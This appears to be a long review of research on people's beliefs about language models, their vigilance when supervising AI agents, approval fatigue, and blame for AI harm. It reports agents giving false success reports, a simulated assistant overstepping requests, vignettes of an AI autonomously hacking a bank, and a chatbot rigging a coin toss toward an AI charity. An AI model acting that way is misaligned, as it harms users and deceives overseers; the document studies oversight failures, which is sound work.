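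### A writing assistant with planted mistakes

The cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues seems to point the other way, because people who learned how the assistant worked left more errors in their letters. The 48 participants had written cover letters before and knew little about AI writing tools. They had up to 20 minutes to write a letter applying for a customer service job at an invented company. Whenever they pressed Tab, the assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the letter, and about two in five suggestions contained a planted mistake.

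The longer of the experiment's two videos showed how to use the assistant and also explained that a language model generates suggestions from the text so far, and that software filters these before displaying them. Afterwards, 79% of the people who had heard this explanation knew about the filter, compared with 21% of the others. But 75% of the people who hadn't heard it already knew that the assistant offers likely continuations of the last sentence, compared with 92% of those who had. Most people in both groups therefore began writing with part of the word-predictor theory, and the experiment mainly tested the effect of adding technical detail to it.

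Rismani and colleagues counted the errors in each finished letter with Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker. Letters from the group with more technical knowledge needed more corrections per word, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67). This group also accepted more faulty suggestions, about 3.3 per 300 words compared with 1.8 for the others. The researchers found no difference in the letters' relevance, clarity or appropriateness of tone.

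Neither group accepted suggestions blindly. About 40% of the assistant's suggestions were faulty, compared with 23% of those accepted by the group with more technical knowledge and 15% of those accepted by the other group. People who knew more about the assistant still avoided most of its mistakes. They were less strict than the other group, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .084).

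The result is tentative. With only 24 people in each group, the true effect on the letters could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations, or from almost nothing to very large. An earlier pilot with eight people also found the opposite difference. Of the suggestions people accepted, 11% were faulty among those with the technical explanation and 22% among those without it. Eight people are too few to provide strong evidence, but the reversal shows how easily a few individuals can change the outcome.

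By chance, the group without the technical explanation also had more native English speakers, 16 of 24 compared with 10 of 24 in the group that received it. When Rismani and colleagues adjusted for native language, the difference in faulty suggestions accepted per word was no longer statistically significant (p = .073). They didn't adjust the Grammarly count, which may need it more because participants wrote about 60% of the text themselves and Grammarly counts their own mistakes along with the assistant's.

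The technical video lasted almost nine minutes and the other about four, so the people who watched the longer one may have been more tired. Five of them answered that the assistant doesn't rely on AI or that they didn't know, while everyone in the other group answered correctly. The researchers think these five misread the question, which contained the word "not". Hasty reading could also explain some of the missed spelling mistakes.

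The statistics have weaknesses too. The researchers had predicted that technical knowledge would reduce errors, and they used a one-sided test, which strictly can't support a result in the opposite direction. A two-sided test on the same figures still gives a p-value of about .025, so this is a smaller concern than the number of comparisons they made. Making many comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, and the researchers didn't correct for this in the exploratory ones, including those on faulty suggestions.

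The experiment gives some reason to doubt that technical knowledge helps people catch spelling mistakes, but only weak evidence that it makes them worse at it.

### Does understanding a model help people catch its errors?

The two experiments tested different faults. Chen and colleagues found that explaining word prediction to people made them more critical of contradictions, while Rismani and colleagues found that technical knowledge made people less strict about spelling and grammar. Both findings could be true, because someone who has learned that a model builds a response one likely word at a time has reason to expect it to contradict itself. They have little reason to expect misspelt words, which are rarely the most likely.

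The assistant's first suggestions were mostly free of spelling mistakes, and Rismani and colleagues added the mistakes with a second request to the model. Participants who understood how the assistant normally worked would therefore have expected good spelling. The explanation of the filter could have misled participants further, because a person who hears that software filters suggestions might reasonably assume that it removes bad ones. The filter actually removed duplicates and blocked content, not mistakes.

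The tasks also gave people different reasons to care about errors. Theta's readers only had to judge an answer, and a contradiction was directly relevant to that judgment. The letter writers had 20 minutes to write something that made them sound employable, and a suggestion with a wrong verb ending could still supply the phrase they needed. Several reported accepting a faulty suggestion and then correcting it. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that putting speed before polish may have been a reasonable choice rather than a failure of understanding.

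Their preferred explanation, overtrust, has only mixed support. The group with more technical knowledge rated the assistant as easier to use (4.38 out of 5, against 3.88), although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But both groups disagreed that the suggestions were free of errors, with average ratings of 2.13 and 1.71. People who trusted the assistant's spelling too much would be unlikely to answer this way.

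Confidence is also a poor explanation of the difference between the experiments. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, people who had watched the machine video were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted than people who had watched nothing. In the second, viewers of the same video were the most critical of contradictions. This suggests that confidence does not always make people careless, at least when their only task is to read.

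The type of error and the demands of the task therefore seem the most plausible explanations, though both effects are modest and either could be partly due to chance. A single experiment could test this by showing people either the technical explanation or an equally long video about something else, then having them look for contradictions, spelling mistakes and false statements, both when judging finished text and when writing their own. If the technical explanation helped people find only contradictions, the type of error would be the reason. If it helped them find all three kinds of error when judging text but not when writing, the task would be the reason.

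Neither experiment settles whether understanding a model helps people deal with faults that leave no trace in the text. Theta's wrong but consistent responses come closest, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the machine video changed how people handled wrong conclusions in particular, because they expected participants not to know the answers. An agent's false report of success can be coherent, like the claim about the platypus, so a user has to look elsewhere for evidence. Neither experiment measured whether people did that. Missed defects in code written by agents are a closer test.

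### Telling people that a chatbot cares or deceives

Persuading people that a chatbot is deceptive appears harder than persuading them that it is kind. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, one group read that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. About half the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model. The rest used a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows fixed rules.

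MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of the people who read that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those who read that it had no motives. Only 44% of those who read that it was manipulative believed it. Liu suggests that this warning led people to form their own opinion instead. They then talked for about half an hour with a chatbot that was offering them support, which is no obvious sign of malice.

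The warning still lowered trust. Among people who used the GPT-3 chatbot, the average trustworthiness rating was 5.13 out of 7 in the caring group, 4.59 in the group that read about no motives, and 3.81 in the manipulative group. With ELIZA, all three averages were close to 2. Evidently, a description can change how people see a fairly capable chatbot but can't make up for obvious failures.

The survey came close to measuring whether people noticed faults when it asked how strongly they agreed that the chatbot often said things that didn't make sense. For GPT-3, the average rating was 2.88 among people who had read that it was manipulative and 2.89 among people who had read that it had no motives. Suspicion alone apparently didn't make people notice, or at least report, more nonsense.

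The results look different when Pataranutaporn and colleagues group people by what they concluded about the chatbot, regardless of what they had read. People who decided it was manipulative rated it 3.81 for nonsense on average, compared with 2.40 among those who decided it was caring. Suspicious people may have read more critically, or people who received more nonsense may have become suspicious. The second explanation is at least as likely, because being randomly assigned to read the warning made no difference.

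A user's beliefs may also affect what a chatbot produces. In GPT-3 conversations with people who saw it as manipulative, both sides' messages became more negative over time. This is plausible because hostile messages in a model's input make hostile or defensive replies more likely. But this comparison, too, groups people by the conclusion they reached, so an unpleasant conversation could have caused the suspicion. If beliefs do affect a chatbot's output, a person's folk theory could influence how often a system fails as well as how often they notice.

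Mental health advice rarely has a single right answer, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured opinions and the tone of conversations, not how many mistakes people caught, so their experiment can't show whether people who suspect a chatbot of deception are better at finding its errors. It does show that telling people to be suspicious doesn't necessarily make them believe the chatbot is deceiving them.

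### Explanations that come with advice

Psychology's near equivalent of a "folk theory" for this subject is a "theory of machine", a set of beliefs about how an intelligent system works and what it can do. The term is modelled on "theory of mind", the ability to infer what other people think and feel. According to *Lay Theories About Artificial Versus Artificial Intelligence*, the framework is specifically meant to describe how people think human and algorithmic judgement differ. In two studies in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), for example, participants consistently judged that AI bases its decisions on reason, while people are driven by emotion. Someone who believes this might be especially suspicious of a machine that contradicts itself, because they expect machines to reason well.

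In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter on advice from ChatGPT. They asked 472 students to estimate quantities such as the number of soccer pitches it would take to hold everyone in Germany. Each student made a first estimate, saw ChatGPT's, and then gave a final one. The researchers measured how far the student moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

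If a student first estimates 1,000, ChatGPT's figure is 3,000, and the student settles on 2,200, the weight is 1,200 / 2,000, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, and 1 means the student adopted it completely.

Some students saw only ChatGPT's number. Others also saw an explanation of how ChatGPT reached it, or could press a button to request one. Both seeing an explanation and being able to request one led students to give the advice more weight. On average, students gave the advice more weight than their own first estimates, whereas people in classic experiments on advice from other people tend to favour their own.

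Unlike the technical explanations in the videos, these give reasons for one answer without describing how a model produces answers, so the experiment didn't induce any of the four folk theories. At most, an orderly explanation could encourage the impression that the model had reasoned its way to the number.

The students did give advice less weight when its explanation suggested that it might be poor. Theta's readers similarly relied less on responses that contradicted themselves. But a fluent explanation for a bad estimate may contain no visible flaws, so explanations could increase reliance on good and bad advice alike. The weight of advice can't show whether this happened, because it measures how far people moved toward the advice, regardless of whether that brought them closer to the truth.

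### Guessing what a model can do from one answer

People also form beliefs about a model by watching it succeed or fail. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had responded to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and literature.

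For most pairs of questions chosen at random, the second question didn't change people's estimates. Someone who sees a model solve a physics problem may expect it to do elementary arithmetic but draw no conclusion about Japanese literature. The researchers therefore used software to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates. The changes were regular enough that a small language model trained on the data could predict many of them from the wording of the questions.

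These habits can lead people to get worse results from a better model. If x is a question, the share of answers that a user gets right is

Σ h(x) × t(x)

where h(x) is the share of the user's questions that are x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind. A user of the first model sees that it can only do arithmetic, asks it nothing else and gets every answer right. A user of the second sees it do advanced calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. This user gets only two-thirds of the answers right, although the second model can do everything the first can and more.

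Something similar happened with real models. Larger models served people better when mistakes mattered little. When mistakes mattered a lot, people should have used a model only where they were very sure of it, but a few good answers had made them overconfident, so the largest models could do worse. These models, such as GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones may have fewer or different odd gaps in their abilities.

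Vafa and colleagues compare this with the way people judge each other's expertise. A person who can do college physics can nearly always do elementary arithmetic, but inferring one skill from the other is unreliable for models. The comparison is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask participants to make the same judgements about people, so the results don't show that participants held the human-like-mind theory. Someone who thinks of a model as a database could reason the same way, by assuming that a database containing college physics would also contain arithmetic.

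The experiment changed people's beliefs about what a model could do, not about what it was. Beliefs about ability may matter just as much for vigilance, because they affect where people check. A user who has seen an agent write excellent code might not think to count the files it has moved, though this example extrapolates from exam-style questions. Vafa and colleagues' participants saw the model's actual answer before they generalised from it, but someone who reads only an agent's closing messages may be generalising from successes that never happened.

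## Studies of people supervising working agents

Someone supervising an agent must repeatedly decide whether to let it act, whether to look at what it has done and whether the result is sound, whereas someone judging a chatbot's answer makes one decision about one piece of text. Researchers have studied this kind of supervision with coding agents and with a simulated personal assistant. None of the studies altered participants' folk theories, and few included questions about their beliefs. They mainly show how strongly other factors affect whether people catch an agent's faults, which gives some idea of how much folk theories could still explain.

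### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they hadn't checked its work. Interviewees checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. One said, "once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". Some skipped checks on purpose, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

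The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code contained a silent defect but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing it in. In the last two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent.

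One task was to add up members' charges and refunds. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same member would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable that merged back-to-back classes. The 39% is therefore more a measure of these six defects than of programmers in general.

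More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, so people may get used to delegating work without getting better at checking it.

### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

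- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check, such as rereading the requirements, running tests or questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a silent defect. They failed to fix 43 of these defects, and for 34 of them they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 when they handed in the work. Their average confidence was only slightly higher for the defects they fixed.

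Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but mainly when comparing ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves highly didn't check noticeably more than people who gave themselves low ratings.

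Nor did visible activity guarantee success. The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. Vigilance, meaning checking that can reveal a failure, begins at the third stage. Participants did some extra checking in more than nine cases out of ten, but were vigilant in only about half. The largest drop was between checking anything and checking something relevant. Many reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without naming a risk. Participants who obtained evidence of a failure usually understood it.

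Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Fixing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that working longer helps people find defects. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably predict who would succeed. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for correct code, so its results can't separate participants' ability to recognize defects from their readiness to flag code as defective.

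### What a visible failure changes

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had worked. Participants had fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback, and they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant, and they recognised what the evidence meant more often. One participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of task.

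Failures during a round had a less certain effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more alert and that a single success may undo this.

The evidence for this is weak. Only six people had a correct task between the visible failure and the silent defect, and one more success would have doubled their 9% success rate. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so if their alertness had only worn off, the rate should have fallen back to around 39%. The correct task may have reassured them more than usual, or the low figure may be partly due to chance.

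### The ironies of automation

Engineers met similar problems long before language models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "ironies of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening, so they are least prepared to step in when the machine fails and they are most needed.

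Later research, including a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, examined complacency and automation bias. Dissanayake and colleagues summarise this research as showing that a system's reliability encourages both, and that trust and workload also affect how much people rely on the system.

Complacency and automation bias may both have occurred in the programming experiment. Participants who accepted the code because it had passed the compulsory checks seem to have been complacent. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. This could be automation bias, or they may have misread the output.

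The experiment supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. It shows that skilled people catch more faults, but one session can't show whether using agents erodes skill. One interviewee did say, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", but theirs is a review and position paper with no new data.

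They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while people supervising an agent are expected to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Mitchell and colleagues review reports of "approval fatigue", in which users who keep getting such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

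Some of the most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were sensible.

A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

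Anthropic used these results to argue that software should review the agent's actions instead. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. The announcement doesn't report whether testers met the command at random points, so those who had already seen 50 requests may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. About 83% approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue built up during the session can't explain those failures.

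The form of the request may also matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its individual permission requests. They may have more preferences about plans, but a plan is also easier to understand than a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports that the paper examines. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those, and requests gave users too little information in 31.

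Clear descriptions don't solve the whole problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action.

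This group approved 40% of the actions that went too far and 94% of those the task required. If a refusal counts as an objection, the hit rate is about 0.60 and the false-alarm rate about 0.06, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 1.8 and a threshold (c) of roughly 0.7. They could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well but refused only when they were very suspicious.

They had only 18 decisions to make, so fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some people may therefore have approved an action because they wanted it, rather than because they failed to notice a problem.

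Another group wrote standing rules in advance and received about 11 requests on average. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison isn't exact, because their own rules determined which requests they saw, but it doesn't suggest that fewer requests made people stricter.

### Approvals and interruptions at work

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses records of people doing their own work with Claude Code to compare new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

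Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for moments when they need to intervene. This is plausible, but some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals, since someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the settings at the time steered new users towards manual approval. Users who were unhappy with the agent may also have left long before their 750th session.

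Interrupting an agent isn't always a sign of vigilance. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The records show how often people stepped in but not how many faults they let through.

These figures also predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making automated review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Many Claude Code users now see far fewer permission requests, so they have more reason to concentrate on the finished work, where silent defects are the main danger.

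Developers already seemed to prefer checking finished work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent and reviewed the results, but rarely watched it work. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable record of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Relying on passing tests would have missed every silent defect in the programming experiment. *SWE-chat* (2026), which examines real coding sessions, similarly finds that users typically catch errors only when they actively inspect the output.

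Reviewers may also become less demanding over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. They approved 30.1% of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. They left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over this period, so reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general.

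Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who trusted the agents for good reason would approve more code but still inspect it closely. However, reviewers who find fewer mistakes also have less to comment on. Better code could therefore explain both the rise in approvals and the drop in comments, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly.

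### What this leaves for folk theories

Only one of these studies asked people directly both how well they understood agents and how carefully they supervised them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood how agents behave and 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, so at least 35.6% gave both answers. About a third of those asked said they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

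Salerno and colleagues report how many people gave each answer, but not whether those who claimed to understand agents were more or less careful. They also didn't ask people what they thought a language model was.

In the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, a few developers described beliefs that guided their supervision. One thought that an agent starts "doing random things" when a long session gives it too much context, and some treated an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Another said language models have only short-term memory and had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it might forget an earlier decision. These beliefs are folk theories in Kempton's sense, and they suggest when to check, but they are narrower than the four theories of what a language model is. The evidence for their effect is also self-reported.

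Influences other than folk theories are easier to measure. In the programming experiment, success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect and from 17% to 57% depending on skill. Visible failures were easier to handle than silent defects because people could see where to look. No study of people supervising agents gives a comparable figure for the effect of a folk theory.

Folk theories could still influence what people decide to check. In 31 of the 71 silent-defect cases, participants never examined a risk specific to the task. Knowing the requirements was more useful here than knowing what the agent was. Participants needed to consider a refund or two classes that shared a boundary, and none of the four theories would suggest either.

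A folk theory might have more influence on whether people think the agent's own assurance is enough or a test is needed. This is a prediction, because Dissanayake and colleagues recorded what participants did but not what they thought the agent was.

The effects of repetition and belief may also be hard to separate. The interviewee who became "mindless" first concluded that the AI was doing a good job. A run of successes may reduce vigilance partly by changing what people believe about an agent's ability. Single answers changed such beliefs in the experiments by Vafa and colleagues. But people who click through their fiftieth request out of boredom may not be applying any folk theory.

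Folk theories therefore probably have a modest effect overall. They probably matter least when requests come quickly or the user lacks the skill to judge the work. They are most likely to help when nothing looks wrong, the user has time to check, and the theory happens to fit the fault.

### An experiment that would join beliefs and supervision

To test this, researchers could combine the videos from Chen and colleagues' experiments with the silent defects used by Dissanayake and colleagues. They would first measure participants' skill and existing folk theories, then randomly assign each person to a video encouraging one of the four theories or to an equally long video about something else. They would then ask about beliefs again to check whether the video had changed them as intended.

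Each participant would then supervise an agent through a series of office tasks, most of which it would do correctly. The faults would need to be of different kinds, such as an invented reference, a lost invoice, or a change to the wrong file followed by a report of success. Researchers would also randomly vary the number of correct tasks before each fault to compare the effects of belief and repetition.

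The researchers could calculate sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) for each kind of fault by recording objections to sound work as well as faulty work. If the deceiver theory only makes people more suspicious, c should fall while d′ stays the same. If the word-predictor theory helps people detect only invented facts, d′ should rise for the references but not for the lost invoices. Records of what participants opened and tested would show whether their theory had changed which checks they made.

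The experiment would need many people. Suppose participants catch 39% of faults after the unrelated video and 49% after one of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, with one fault per person, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.39 × 0.61 + 0.49 × 0.51] / (0.49 − 0.39)² ≈ 380

Five groups would require about 1,900 people, though fewer would be enough if each person encountered several faults. That is far more than the 36 programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, but less than twice the number of testers that Anthropic's vendor recruited for a single planted command. At the end, the researchers could reveal the faults and ask participants how they would divide the blame among themselves, the agent, its developer and its deployer. This would provide evidence on both vigilance and blame from the same people.

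## Experiments on who is blamed when an AI system causes harm

People who learn that an AI system has caused harm may blame the system, its user, its developer, its deployer or the victim. Psychologists study these judgements mainly with vignettes, which are short invented stories. They can change the details of a story between groups of readers. Readers already know what went wrong, so the experiments measure blame but not vigilance. Some vignettes involve agents, and others involve chatbots or older algorithms. Few experiments asked people what they thought an AI system was, so most of the link between folk theories and blame has to be inferred from a general theory of how people blame.

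### The path model of blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) set out the questions that people answer before they blame someone. They call this the path model because the answer to one question determines which comes next. An office worker might go through these questions after finding that an invoice is missing from a folder an AI agent sorted.

1. **Did something violate a norm?** It did, because the folder should contain every invoice.
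2. **Did somebody cause it?** If no person or group did, the worker may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame.
3. **Did they do it on purpose?**

If the worker decides that somebody removed the invoice on purpose, the worker then asks why, and assigns little blame for a good reason, such as a court order to delete it, and a lot for a bad one. If the worker decides that it was an accident, the worker asks instead whether the person had a duty to prevent the loss and whether they had the capacity to. An earlier chapter, *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012), divides capacity into foreseeing the harm and being able to avert it. A user who did not know that two invoices shared a name could not easily have foreseen that one would overwrite the other.

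People can also blame someone for harm that another creature caused. When a dog bites a child in a park, people blame the owner because the owner could and should have kept it on a leash. A user who gives an agent access to a folder and then leaves the room is in a similar position.

People place little of the blame on the dog itself. Malle and colleagues think people blame only those who can understand norms and adjust their behaviour to them, and that this is why people excuse infants. People might therefore see an AI system that causes harm as the wrong kind of thing to blame.

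Other psychologists doubt that people always go through the questions in this order. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply co-written by Barbara Spellman, argues that blame and judgements of cause can influence each other. Someone who already dislikes AI companies might be quicker to conclude that the company caused the loss. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, propose that victim blaming may be an exception to standard models.

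### Where folk theories enter the path

People who hold the word-predictor theory can be expected to stop at the second question when judging the machine. In their view it only produces likely words, so it is no more to blame for the missing invoice than a storm is for a flood. They would then look for a person who had a duty to prevent the loss, such as the user who relied on the machine or the company that sold it. People who hold the lookup theory would also blame a person, because somebody must have stored the wrong information or worded the request badly.

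People who hold the human-like-mind theory can ask all of these questions about the machine itself. If it lost an invoice, they might accept that the loss was an accident but still blame it for not counting the files, as a conscientious colleague would have. The deceiver theory implies that the harm was intentional. If people think the company is the deceiver, they can see profit as its motive, but that does little to excuse the harm.

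Interviews give these predictions some support. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, showed 28 people without AI expertise a series of invented conversations with a chatbot. In one, the chatbot helped plan a holiday in Hawaii and recommended a hotel inside a volcano. Interviewees described its falsehoods as unintentional errors 19 times and as deception 7 times. One of those who saw an error explained that AI is good at predicting which text fits a pattern, "rather than verifying facts". This explanation is the word-predictor theory, and the interviewee who gave it judged the falsehoods unintentional, as the path model would suggest.

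Interviewees were more suspicious of another conversation, in which the chatbot proposed a coin toss, with a donation to an AI welfare charity if the human lost, and then won three times in a row. They mentioned manipulation, cheating or other trickery 20 times. A chatbot's behavior can evidently affect whether people see intent, whatever theory they began with.

Interviewees also blamed humans in every conversation. Some held the programmer responsible for anything the chatbot did. More knowledgeable users frequently said that the person in the conversation had written a poor prompt. Perhaps people who know how to get better results from a chatbot see a bad result as preventable. In the path model, the user then had more capacity to prevent it and so gets more blame. Banks interpreted the interviews alone and doesn't report how many people gave each explanation. If the pattern is real, users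 who understand chatbots well may blame other users more.

### An AI that hacks a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how blame changes when an AI system has more freedom to act. In their vignettes, a widely used AI breaks into hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user. British and American participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

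In the first experiment, which had 50 participants, Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI worked out for itself that hacking was the best way. Participants' blame ratings averaged 78 for the AI and 45 for Brown. They most often explained their ratings in terms of intent and foresight (26% of explanations), followed by the AI's autonomy (20%) and the breaking of norms (18%).

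Later experiments, with about 160 people each, changed who decided what, added a developer, or described the AI as two parts.

| What happened in the vignette | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 | |
| The AI decided by itself to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 | |
| The user ordered the hacking; the developer had ignored a danger found in its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
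| The AI chose hacking; the developer hadn't tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| The user ordered the hacking; the AI had two parts | 93 | Language model 48, agentic part 50 | |
| The AI chose hacking; the AI had two parts | 28 | Language model 70, agentic part 79 | |

The path model fits the main result. When Brown ordered the hacking, he intended the crime and the AI carried it out. When he asked only for money, he intended nothing illegal, so people could blame him only for failing to prevent what the AI did. They also rated his ability to foresee it lower than the AI's (42 versus 69). Letting the AI choose its goal as well as its method did not increase the blame it received, so blame seems to have depended on who chose the crime.

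A strict believer in the word-predictor theory wouldn't credit a machine with foresight at all. But Carro and Lagnado didn't ask participants what they thought an AI was, and their vignette largely settled that question by describing the AI as having taken the initiative, analysed its options and made an autonomous decision. Participants who doubted that a language model can do such things had to suspend their doubts or ignore the story. If the vignette had described the same crime as the output of a text generator in a loop of tool calls, participants might have given the AI lower ratings and someone else higher ones.

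### The same act by a human

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. They compared the ratings with those from the original stories.

| Part played | Blame if an AI played it | Blame if a human played it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack the bank | 57 | 87 |
| Hacked the bank on the other's orders | 47 | 87 |
| Asked the other only to make money | 26 | 50 |
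| Chose to hack the bank when asked only for money | 74 | 94 |

People blamed a human more than an AI for every part. The difference was largest for following an order to hack, presumably because a human can refuse. Carro and Lagnado similarly suggest that participants saw the AI as having little freedom to depart from its instructions. People blamed an AI that chose to hack (74) much more than a user who had made a careless request, but less than a human who chose to hack.

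### Adding a developer and taking the system apart

In the version where the developer hadn't tested the AI properly, Brown made his request and went grocery shopping, leaving the AI unsupervised. The developer pointed out that users are supposed to watch the AI continuously and that doing so might have revealed the crime in time. This vignette comes closest of all to testing how much people blame a user for not being vigilant.

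Participants gave Brown a blame rating of 36, compared with 82 for the developer and 68 for the AI. In the earlier story, which had no developer and didn't mention supervision, Brown's rating was 50. Readers of the new story apparently did not accept the developer's argument that the user should have been watching. But the new story added neglect by both the developer and Brown, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of Brown's shopping trip. The trip may have increased his blame while the developer's failure reduced it by more.

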